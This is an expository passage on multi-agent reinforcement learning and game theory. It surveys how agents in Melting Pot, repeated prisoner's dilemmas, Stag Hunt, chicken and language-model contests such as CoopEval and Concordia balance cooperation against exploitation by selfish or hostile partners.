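In the Prisoner's Dilemma, shared rewards make an agent exploitable. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Cooperating adds 2 to the pair's total against either kind of partner. An agent rewarded for that total should therefore cooperate even with a known defector, although it would itself get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

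Commons Harvest has a similar conflict. Sixteen players pick apples, which grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Players who strip a patch bare gain briefly but leave everyone fewer apples to pick later. The table gives V-MPO's average rewards in both games as the number of defectors or greedy harvesters rises.

| Game | Strangers | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | 7.3 | 18.6 |
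| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 of 8 players | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Commons Harvest | None | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| Commons Harvest | 2 of 16 players | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| Commons Harvest | 6 of 16 players | 15.9 | 13.4 |

Prosocial training helps a great deal when everyone has had it, but the benefit shrinks quickly as selfish strangers join. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors eliminated it. In Commons Harvest, some of the benefit remained with two greedy harvesters, but none with six. The scores of selfishly trained agents barely changed, because they already behaved much like the strangers. A3C and OPRE followed the same pattern, although prosocial A3C had almost no advantage left with two greedy harvesters.

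### Clean Up

In Clean Up, seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Suppose a player who cleans for a while misses out on 10 apples but makes 35 more grow, which all seven players share equally. The cleaner ends up 5 apples worse off, so a selfish agent stays in the orchard, but the group's average rises by 25/7, or about 3.6 apples, so a prosocial agent cleans.

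All three selfish versions averaged 0 points in training, while the prosocial versions averaged between 36.9 and 188.6. Leibo and colleagues found that only the prosocial versions learned policies significantly better than random. When three of the seven players were free-riders who never cleaned, prosocial V-MPO agents earned 28.4 points each and selfish ones earned 0. The free-riders took advantage of the prosocial agents, but the prosocial agents would have earned nothing if they had also refused to clean.

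Background agents also tended to earn more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The exceptions were the chemistry and cooking games, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play well. Higher rewards for the background agents can be a sign that they are exploiting the prosocial ones. In Melting Pot's version of chicken, two players who both yield get 3 each, but if only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. Prosocial agents greatly raised the background agents' rewards in this game, probably in part by yielding to them.

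### Melting Pot 2.0

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou et al., 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and repeated the comparison with three training runs per method instead of one. Prosocial agents again did worse overall but best in Clean Up. This time they also did best in Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and two versions of Commons Harvest.

Agapiou and colleagues gave A3C and OPRE a component that adjusts for reward size, retuned the training settings and wrote new scenarios. Any of these changes could explain the better results in Stag Hunt. The 2021 scores in that game are therefore weak evidence that shared-reward training makes agents fail with strangers, although the overall deficit appeared in both studies.

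Rescaled scores can also mislead. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. In some of the cooking scenarios, the random agent beat all the trained agents because it stayed out of the way of the competent background agents.

### The 2023 contest

In 2023, researchers from several universities, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation ran a public contest on four of the substrates, asking for agents that would cooperate with strangers without being too easy to exploit. In *Melting Pot Contest*, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report that more than 600 people took part. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the final ranking used 51 that the organisers had held back. Of the 23 teams in the final, 8 scored higher than the best baseline from *Melting Pot 2.0*.

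The winning team wrote a separate set of rules for each game, including rules for telling its own agents from strangers, and did not use machine learning. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn points by claiming walls. They can also break into other rooms and permanently remove other players. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the team's agents opened with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour who didn't perform it as a stranger. They then attacked strangers they could reach.

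This opening is a handshake like those that appear in adversarial-diversity training, except that the developers wrote it on purpose. Several other teams did the same. Trivedi and colleagues describe a game in which two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory. In one Clean Up scenario, a background agent reciprocated by cleaning only if others did. Focal agents lined up to identify one another, then exploited this reciprocity by cleaning until the background agent joined in and then leaving to eat apples.

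One of the leading entries trained its agents on the sum of all players' rewards, using a value decomposition network, which eases credit assignment by learning how much each agent contributes to the total. Its developers found that agents trained without competitors developed bad habits in Clean Up and the berry-growing game Allelopathic Harvest, so they added other players to the training games, including a selfish one in Clean Up. They also wrote rules by hand to help their agents recognise one another. The entry's success is therefore not evidence that shared rewards alone prepare agents for strangers.

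Another team trained agents on the group's average reward in Clean Up and experimented with training partners whose reward fell as that average rose. These partners are hostile in the strict sense, but the team did not report how much training with them helped.

### Counting only the focal agents' rewards

The contest's scoring rewarded focal agents for eliminating unfamiliar background agents. Suppose two focal agents and one background agent share a territory and earn 30 points each. If the focal agents eliminate the background agent and then earn 40 each, their score rises from 30 to 40, although the total for all three falls from 90 to 80.

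Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as achieving one's goals in ways that also benefit others, and they chose scenarios in which they expected cooperation to be beneficial. But they found that teams with high focal scores often left the background agents with low rewards, especially when the teams' agents followed hand-written rules. They concluded that future contests should use several measures of welfare. They also recommended ranking entries on each game separately, because the top two teams had done very well in a few games and badly in others.

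Scoring the total reward of all players would create the opposite problem by favouring agents that let themselves be exploited. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with a defector earns the pair 4 points, while one that defends itself by defecting earns the pair only 2. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total would also be useless in zero-sum games, where it is always zero. Reporting the focal and background rewards side by side would show whether an agent exploits strangers and whether they exploit it.

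### Training for Melting Pot

*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a ranked policy memory to prepare agents for unfamiliar players. During training, the algorithm saves copies of the agents' policies and groups them by the score they earned. At the start of some games, it picks a group at random for each player, then a policy from that group. The agents therefore practise with both skilled players and players that have barely learned the game.

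The method improved on MAPPO, a standard multi-agent learning method, by an average of about 402% across six substrates, with one scenario each. In Pure Coordination, agents scored 0.76 when the algorithm grouped saved policies by score and 0.22 when it drew them without regard to score.

Qiu and colleagues motivate their method with the example of an agent that has learned to hunt stag and then meets a partner who hunts hare. But their Stag Hunt test put the agent among seven stag players, so it didn't measure whether the method works with a partner who hunts hare. The saved policies differ mainly in skill, since they all come from agents learning the same task.

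Other researchers varied the training partners' motives. In psychology, social value orientation describes how much a person cares about other people's outcomes compared with their own. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, express it as an angle θ and train each partner on the reward

r · cos θ + r̄ · sin θ,

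where r is its own reward and r̄ is the average reward of the other players. At 0° the partner is selfish, and at 45° it gives both terms equal weight. Their two-player games used partners at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The partner at −15° is mildly hostile, because it would give up as much as 0.27 points of its own reward to take 1 point from the other player.

They then trained a selfish agent to do as well as possible with this mixed group and tested it on scenarios from *Melting Pot 2.0*. In Stag Hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect with defectors, and its rescaled score was 0.876, compared with 0.850 for an ordinary selfish agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to defect with everyone and scored 0.738, compared with 0.754 for the ordinary agent. It also did not beat the ordinary agent in the other two games.

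The difference between Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma arose because each partner had learned either to cooperate or to defect regardless of what the other player did. In Stag Hunt, the best response is to do what the partner does, so training with a mixed group teaches the agent to pay attention to its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to both kinds of partner, so varied motives are not enough, and some training partners must also reward cooperation and punish defection.

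*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which adjusts the agent's policy to the players it meets. The method keeps records of how earlier teammates and opponents behaved, retrieves relevant ones during play, and uses a second neural network to generate settings for the policy. Wang, Jin and colleagues criticise the ranked policy memory for largely ignoring opponents, and report better results than earlier methods in StarCraft, Overcooked and Melting Pot. A manipulative partner could still mislead the agent, as it could an ad hoc agent that matches teammates to known types.

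### How hostile the strangers are

Most background agents in Melting Pot's mixed-motive games are selfish or follow a fixed habit. A defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma collects "defect" tokens because its designers rewarded it for that, and it gains nothing extra when the focal agent does badly. Opponents that gain exactly what the focal agents lose appear only in zero-sum games such as Capture the Flag, where Leibo and colleagues made no comparison with prosocial agents.

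The aggressors in Territory: Rooms come closer to hostility. They learned alongside extremely destructive players, so they readily attack their neighbours, although their aim is still to claim territory. When one focal agent joined eight of them, all six versions in the 2021 experiment did badly. Selfish A3C fell from 236.3 points in training to 27.3, and prosocial V-MPO fell from 233.3 to 4.3. An exploiter trained on this scenario scored 273.4, so a high score was possible. Evidently, training on individual reward did not adequately prepare agents for aggression.

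Some background agents respond to what the focal agent does. In chicken, for example, one type watches for players who are about to yield and then presses on against them. But the designers trained these agents before the test and then froze them, so none has trained against the particular agent it faces. The suite also includes exploiters, but they look for weaknesses in the background agents, not the focal ones.

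Researchers could instead freeze the focal agents and train a background agent to minimise their rewards, as Gleave and colleagues did with simulated humanoids. Stag Hunt would be a good first test because hunting hare guarantees an agent 2 points per encounter. An agent that always hunts stag would get 0 each time it met such an attacker. One that switched to hare after its first bad encounter would lose only 2 points in total, unless the attacker could get it to hunt stag again.

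## The trade-off between cooperating and being exploited

In repeated Stag Hunt, an agent can hunt stag until its partner hunts hare, and hunt hare from then on. This agent cooperates with willing partners and loses little to the rest. In other games, an agent may have to choose between more cooperation and better protection from exploitation.

### Three criteria for a learning agent

In 2004, the computer scientists Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three criteria for an agent that plays the same game many times with the same partner. As DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) summarise them in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, the agent should

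- come close to a best response against a chosen class of partners, such as those that react only to the last few rounds
- reach an efficient outcome with a copy of itself, so that neither could do better without the other doing worse
- never average much less than its maximin value, whoever the partner is, a property called safety.

Zero-shot coordination covers partners from separate training runs as well as copies of the agent, but only if they were built for the same setting. It also has no safety requirement. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent earns 0 with a hostile partner, although it could have guaranteed itself about 0.099. In some common-payoff games, safety is too weak a requirement to be useful. Hanabi's maximin value is 0, so every agent counts as safe, however gullible it is.

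In zero-sum games, an agent can play safely and still exploit weak opponents. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) presents an algorithm that wins at least as much as the maximin strategy against any opponent and exploits opponents that stray from equilibrium. It begins exploiting some of them later than an ordinary learning algorithm, but the ordinary algorithm loses to an opponent that plays close to equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an agent can't cooperate without first risking some of its payoff.

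### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. In the Melting Pot payoffs used earlier, players get 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round. Over ten rounds it earns 9, only 1 less than the maximin total of 10, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0.

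Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each over the same ten rounds. The constant defector earns 13 and could have earned 30 by cooperating, so a selfish partner has a good reason to cooperate. A hostile partner has no such reason, but it can't push tit-for-tat more than 1 point below the maximin total, because it must cooperate with a defecting tit-for-tat player before it can exploit that player again.

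Tit-for-tat fails to sustain cooperation when players sometimes misread each other's moves. Suppose Ann cooperates, but Bob misreads her move as a defection. Bob defects in the next round, Ann copies him in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting, averaging 2 points each per round instead of 3. Another misreading may restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If both players misread moves at the same small rate, all four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run, and the average is (3 + 4 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2. Making errors rarer delays this decline but doesn't prevent it.

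The usual remedy is to forgive each apparent defection with probability g. At g = 1/3, one misreading leads to two retaliations on average instead of an endless series, and a selfish partner still gains nothing by defecting as long as g is below 2/3. But against a constant defector, the player now averages only 1 − g points per round, or about 0.67, and so loses a third of a point every round instead of 1 point overall. The player could stop forgiving once defections become more common than misreadings would explain, but a patient exploiter would then defect just rarely enough for its defections to look like misreadings.

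Many learning algorithms never find tit-for-tat because they minimise external regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of partner moves. When two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds, each earns 300. Constant defection against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 400, so each player has a regret of 100. But a tit-for-tat partner would have stopped cooperating after the first round, so constant defection would have earned 4 in that round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 103.

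In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out that two players who both minimise external regret end up defecting. They propose a measure that accounts for how the partner would have responded, and two tit-for-tat players do well on this measure.

### Tit-for-tat in larger games

Tit-for-tat assumes that every move is clearly either cooperation or defection. In the Coin Game, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017, a red and a blue player pick up coins on a grid. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. When the red player steps towards a blue coin, it may be about to take the coin or just passing by.

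Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, works in four steps.

1. Before play, the developer trains a cooperative policy for each player, which together maximise their total reward, and a punishment policy.
2. During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy and compares the partner's moves with those that the partner's cooperative policy would have chosen. If a move gained the partner something extra, the agent adds the gain to a running debit.
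3. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent switches to the punishment policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
4. The agent then goes back to cooperating.

If red takes a blue coin, for example, the debit rises by 1, and the agent punishes red until red has lost more than 1 point. The threshold lets small errors pass, but it also lets a partner keep small gains. Stastny and colleagues tried to estimate the debit by simulating how the game would continue after each move, but the results were so noisy that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They compared immediate rewards instead. The method also requires the agent to know its partner's reward function, which an agent meeting a stranger usually won't.

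### Two ideas of what cooperation means

Both players may want to cooperate and still disagree about which outcome counts as cooperation. Stastny and colleagues study a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. Bach gives the highest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most. Alternating between them gives averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximise the product of the two payoffs, another common standard of fairness. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is best by all three standards.

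*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an early draft of this work by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, reports scores for approximate Markov tit-for-tat over 40 training runs. Some agents aimed for the highest total reward, while others also subtracted a penalty for inequality.

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
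| Both maximise the total, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality, trained together or separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents with different standards earned nothing because they kept choosing different composers. Neither agent gains from a mismatch, so the method doesn't count it as defection, and the agents weren't punishing each other.

The draft also reports tests of LOLA, a method in which each learner considers how its update will affect the other's learning. LOLA has no explicit standard of fairness, and different runs settled on different outcomes. Its average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, LOLA agents from separate runs still cooperated.

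Stastny and colleagues did see punishment in a modified Coin Game. Both players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it. This always gives the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The player who benefits less should sometimes take a disagreement coin under an objective that penalises inequality, but an agent that maximises the total payoff treats this as defection and punishes it.

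One remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable standards. If the partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its own list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. With this remedy, coordination in Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the two agents' lists had no standard in common.

A longer list also makes the agent easier to exploit. Suppose two flexible agents end up with each composer half the time. The developers then face these average payoffs, with player 1's first:

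| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The developers are playing a game of chicken. Each does best by insisting if the other is flexible and by being flexible if the other insists, but if both insist, both get nothing.

An agent can be somewhat flexible without rewarding insistence. Say player 1 prefers Bach, which gives an agreeable partner 1 point. To keep an insistent partner from averaging more than that, player 1 can join it in Stravinsky at most half the time. If player 1 joins exactly half the time, both average 1 point, which is better than 0 but only half of what they would get by always agreeing on Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues prove that limits of this kind apply generally. A policy that does better than its limit with partners who follow other standards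 is no longer part of an equilibrium, because some partner can gain by insisting.

In a common-payoff game, flexibility doesn't expose an agent to exploitation, so developers can train coordination agents to be as accommodating as possible. But an agent trained this way is easy to exploit once its partner's interests differ from its own.

### An impossibility result

A learning agent may also have to take risks to find out what kind of partner it has. DiGiovanni and Tewari repeat an example from Powers and Shoham, in which the partner in a prisoner's dilemma may always cooperate or play "grim trigger". Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. The best response to the constant cooperator is to defect and earn 4 per round, while the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate and earn 3. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, but after that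 it can earn at most 1 per round against grim trigger, so no algorithm can guarantee a best response to both.

Learning to cooperate can be impossible even with partners that, unlike grim trigger, forgive. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that, in repeated games with the same payoff table in every round, no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner, even if each partner is certain to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

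A simplified version of the argument uses two levers. If both players pull the same lever, each gets 1 point. The partner can also sit out, and then both get 0. For any learner that doesn't randomise, we can list the levers it would pull for as long as it earns nothing.

- If the learner eventually settles on one lever, say the left, pair it with a partner that sits out until the agent pulls the right lever at some later point. From then on, the partner copies the agent's previous pull.
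- If the learner keeps switching for ever, pair it with a partner that sits out until the agent stays with its lever in a round when the learner would have switched. This partner also copies the agent from then on.

Both partners will cooperate with an agent that consistently pulls the right lever, even if it starts doing so late. But the learner never makes the move that would get its partner to cooperate, so it earns 0 in every round. An agent that always pulled the right lever would earn 1 per round after a finite wait. The argument for learners that randomise is longer.

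These partners are contrived. Their designer must be able to predict the learner's moves, and the partners give up their own reward by sitting out. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt rationally to the learner's behaviour. A partner trying to maximize its own reward would start pulling the left lever once the learner had settled on it.

Liu and colleagues instead restrict the players' memory, so a partner can't keep punishing a mistake from the distant past. With unlimited memory, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent's average result may never catch up with the best it could have had. They show that an agent can do better if players behave similarly after similar histories and the strategies used for comparison don't change too much. One of their algorithms also requires opponents to change strategy slowly.

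### A possibility result

DiGiovanni and Tewari designed an algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), that adapts to several types of partner without making it profitable to bully the agent. They illustrate the problem with the game of chicken. If both players yield, each gets 0.5. If only one yields, that player gets 0.25 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, both get nothing. The best response to a partner who never yields is to yield, but an agent that learns this gives selfish partners a reason not to yield.

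An agent can meet all three of Powers and Shoham's criteria and still have this weakness. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore also require that a bully earn no more than its share of a fair bargain. They define the fair bargain as the one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In chicken, under this bargain, the players take turns yielding and average 0.625 each.

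LAFF has a different target for each type of partner:

| Partner | LAFF's target | Target in chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule based on recent rounds, and isn't a bully | The best response to that rule | Depends on the rule |
| Learns to respond to the agent and accepts any bargain | The best bargain the agent can enforce | 1 |
| Learns to respond to the agent but insists on a fair share | The fair bargain | 0.625 |
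| Anything else | The maximin value | 0.25 |

The algorithm starts with the more ambitious targets and tries a method suited to each. It moves on to another target if its average reward falls short of the current one by more than an allowed margin, which shrinks over time. DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3). The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3), so reducing it to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

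Against a bully that always presses on in chicken, LAFF alternates between yielding and pressing on, as it would under the fair bargain. The bully averages (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would get by taking turns. LAFF averages (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125, half its maximin value. LAFF must give up safety to make bullying unprofitable, so its guarantee against arbitrary partners excludes those who would get more than a fair share from an agent playing safe.

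This threat works only if the partner cares about its own reward. A selfish bully has a reason to stop, but if a hostile one continues in order to hurt the agent, LAFF's retaliation increases the damage. Against a hostile partner, the agent should yield and keep its 0.25. However, the agent may be unable to tell from the partner's moves whether the partner is selfish or hostile.

DiGiovanni and Tewari also ran a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games. These are some of the average rewards, where Bully is an algorithm that insists on its own best bargain and Q-learning is a standard method that learns to give in:

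| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | Q-learning | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Bully | LAFF | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Bully | Bully | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| LAFF | LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A developer who expects to meet LAFF does best in this pool by also choosing LAFF, so a pair of LAFF agents is stable. But Bully paired with Q-learning is also stable, and two developers who both choose Bully will do badly. LAFF's performance also fell short of the theory. In three games, its regret against some partners that weren't bullies kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds, perhaps because 200,000 rounds were too few or its switching margins were poorly tuned.

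The two theorems are compatible because they cover different partners. Loftin and Oliehoek consider every partner that would cooperate with some unchanging strategy. LAFF is guaranteed to achieve cooperation only with partners that follow fixed rules or that learn to respond in a specified way. The fixed rules must use a short memory and give every move some probability in every situation, so that the agent can always recover from a mistake. This requirement excludes grim trigger. The partners that sit out in the lever example fit neither description. LAFF would treat them as arbitrary opponents and aim for its maximin value, which is 0 in that game because the partner can always sit out.

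### Preparing for the worst mixture of partners

Developers can also build in caution during training. The simplest way is to train the agent for the worst partner it could meet, but in many common-payoff games the worst partner leaves it nothing to learn. *A Minimax-Bayes Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, an earlier version of the work by Villin and colleagues, instead starts with a finite set of partners and trains the agent for the hardest mixture of them. If β is a distribution over the test situations these partners create and U(π, β) is the agent's expected reward, the agent chooses π to achieve

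max over π of min over β of U(π, β).

The resulting policy earns at least this amount for any mixture of partners, provided they all come from the set. The common practice of training on an equal mixture guarantees good results only for that mixture.

Maximising the worst-case reward can still make an agent too cautious. Consider a single round of Stag Hunt with Melting Pot's payoffs, where hunting hare earns 2 and hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. The set of partners contains one stag hunter and one hare hunter. If the agent hunts stag with probability x, its expected reward is 2 + 2x with the stag hunter and 2 − 2x with the hare hunter. The worst mixture of partners contains only hare hunters, so the agent sets x to 0 and never cooperates.

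The paper's alternative is to minimise regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward possible in the same situation. Regret is 2 − 2x with the stag hunter and 2x with the hare hunter, so the agent minimises its worst-case regret at x = 1/2, where regret is 1 with either partner. As in ROTATE, a saboteur that gives every agent the same low reward causes no regret, so it has no effect on training. But if the agent could have escaped the saboteur by leaving, staying does cause regret, so the agent has a reason to learn to leave.

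The training partners differed in how much weight they gave to the group's reward and to avoiding losses. In experiments that included coordination tasks from Melting Pot, the method produced more robust agents than self-play, fictitious play (which trains against a record of past policies) and training on an equal mixture. The advantage remained when teammates adapted during play. This supports choosing the mixture of training partners carefully, but the partners all had a common objective, so the results provide little evidence about hostile ones.

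### When caution destroys cooperation

Another form of caution is to make the agent averse to risk. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make cooperation collapse more easily. In its setting, both agents are still learning in a repeated Stag Hunt, and each occasionally tries the other action to see what happens. With the same payoffs as before, an agent that cares only about its average reward hunts stag when its partner hunts stag with probability q > 0.5.

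Two agents that hunt stag 60% of the time are just above this threshold. A few exploratory hare hunts by one agent can push its partner's estimate of that rate below the threshold. The partner then hunts stag less often, which gives the first agent a reason to do the same, and ordinary learning won't reverse the decline. Ganguly and colleagues note that an agent can't tell from its partner's actions alone whether the partner is exploring or has changed its policy.

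A risk-averse agent subtracts a penalty for variability. The reward from stag is either 4 or 0, with a mean of 4q and a standard deviation of 4√(q(1 − q)), while the reward from hare is always 2. If the penalty is half the standard deviation, the agent hunts stag only when

4q − 2√(q(1 − q)) > 2, or q > 0.72.

The penalty applies only to the cooperative action, because only that action's payoff depends on the partner. An agent guarding against an unreliable partner therefore stops cooperating with partners who hunt stag 60% or 70% of the time, even though cooperating with them would give a higher average payoff.

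Risk aversion favours the action whose payoff depends less on the partner. In Stag Hunt that is the uncooperative action, but in the work of Qu and colleagues free-riding was the riskier choice, so risk aversion favoured cooperation.

Ganguly and colleagues propose leaving the rewards alone and making the agent learn more slowly from stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable. The agent keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag, and multiplies each update from a stag hunt by

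τ = 1/(1 + β p̂(1 − p̂)),

where β sets the strength of the effect. Updates from hare hunts stay the same.

Suppose β is 1, p̂ and q are both 0.5, and the agent has recently averaged 3 points. The learning method compares each reward with that average, so hare counts as 2 − 3 = −1. Stag counts as +1 half the time and −3 half the time, so it also averages −1. A factor of τ = 0.8 changes stag's average to −0.8, and the agent leans towards stag. If its recent average had been only 1 point, both actions would have averaged +1, and the same factor would have made the agent lean towards hare. The method can therefore help agents keep cooperating, but it may not help them start cooperating or resume after cooperation breaks down.

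In an experiment, the agent with slower updates settled on stag while one trained with the standard method kept wavering, but the partner varied at random and was not trying to exploit either agent. A partner that always hunts hare soon becomes predictable, so τ returns to 1 and the agent learns at full speed. The method slows learning most when the partner fails to cooperate about half the time, and a hostile partner could exploit this by being unreliable on purpose.

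## Language-model agents with selfish or hostile counterparts

Most of the agents described so far learned about partners by playing games. A language model starts out knowing much more about how partners behave, because its training text contains many lies, bargains and broken promises. Developers then usually train it to be helpful to whoever addresses it. People now use such agents to negotiate, make bookings and write code alongside agents that work for other people, whose interests may differ.

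### What stands in for the shared reward

A language-model agent and its counterpart usually have no common reward, but a model trained to be helpful tends to respond as if they had one, treating messages as information to use or requests to fulfil. This is sensible if the sender wants the agent to succeed, as a partner in a common-payoff game does, but risky when a seller's agent says that another buyer is waiting, since the claim may be false and meant to draw a higher offer.

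This is only an analogy. Hanabi agents are trained only with partners that share their interests, whereas a developer can instruct a language model to doubt what it hears. From the analogy, we would expect language-model agents to be credulous but not necessarily generous, because trusting a message is different from caring about the sender's payoff. To show that helpfulness training causes credulity, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without that training. The experiments below mostly vary the partner or the rules instead.

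### Selfish play in simple games

Language models are not generous when they have their own points to win. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) paired six models in every combination and told each to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0.

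In this and three similar games, played once, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average score was 0.07. GPT-4o scored −0.13 because the others usually defected when it cooperated.

Defecting is the best response in a single prisoner's dilemma, so the other models were not reasoning badly. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways that can make cooperation worthwhile.

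- **Repetition.** After each round, the same players meet again with probability 0.8, so they play five rounds on average. Against grim trigger, which never forgives a defection, an agent that defects at once expects 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 points, while one that cooperates expects 5 × 2 = 10.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners each round but see the new partner's recent record. In a longer version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
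- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party move for them. The mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect on behalf of one who delegates alone.
- **Contracts.** Players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The last column below comes from a simulation in which better-scoring models gradually replace worse ones.

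| Rules | Average score | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, longer version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation between selfish players, so the poor results for reputation surprised them. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record, so players gained very little from a good reputation.

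None of these games included a model whose goal was to make another fail. The contract in the example would still protect an agent from a hostile partner, since a cooperator gets 2 points whatever its partner does, but a hostile partner can refuse to sign. The agent should then defect, which guarantees it 1 point. Refusal is a warning sign, because a selfish partner gains by signing. It doesn't prove hostility, because models don't always choose what benefits them. GPT-4o and the Qwen model often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating would have benefited them.

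### The Concordia contest

Matrix games don't test most of what language models are good at. The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, put agents into written stories instead. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports the results. Entrants all wrote code around the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that none could buy a better one. A program called the game master turned the agents' stated intentions into events.

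The contest had five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants talking before they play games such as chicken. Teams practised with background players designed to be open to cooperation. The final test used 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar background players, some of them uncooperative. As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority. The best entries then played one another.

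The 25 entries averaged 0.426, where 0 is the lowest score possible in a scenario and 1 the highest. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. The need for any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Skill at persuasion was the main difference between the best entries and the baseline, while the weakest entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

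This second weakness matters when counterparts are selfish. A worker who stays at work during a strike keeps earning wages and still benefits if the strikers win a pay rise. Seeing through the worker's excuses doesn't help the strikers unless they can also persuade the worker to join or penalize staying at work.

The average includes both cooperative and uncooperative counterparts, so it doesn't show how well the entries coped with uncooperative ones. Gemma 2 was a small model that sometimes produced no usable output, and several teams reported much higher scores during practice than in the final. Low scores may therefore reflect general weakness or overfitting as much as a lack of social skill.

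### Separate agents for separate users

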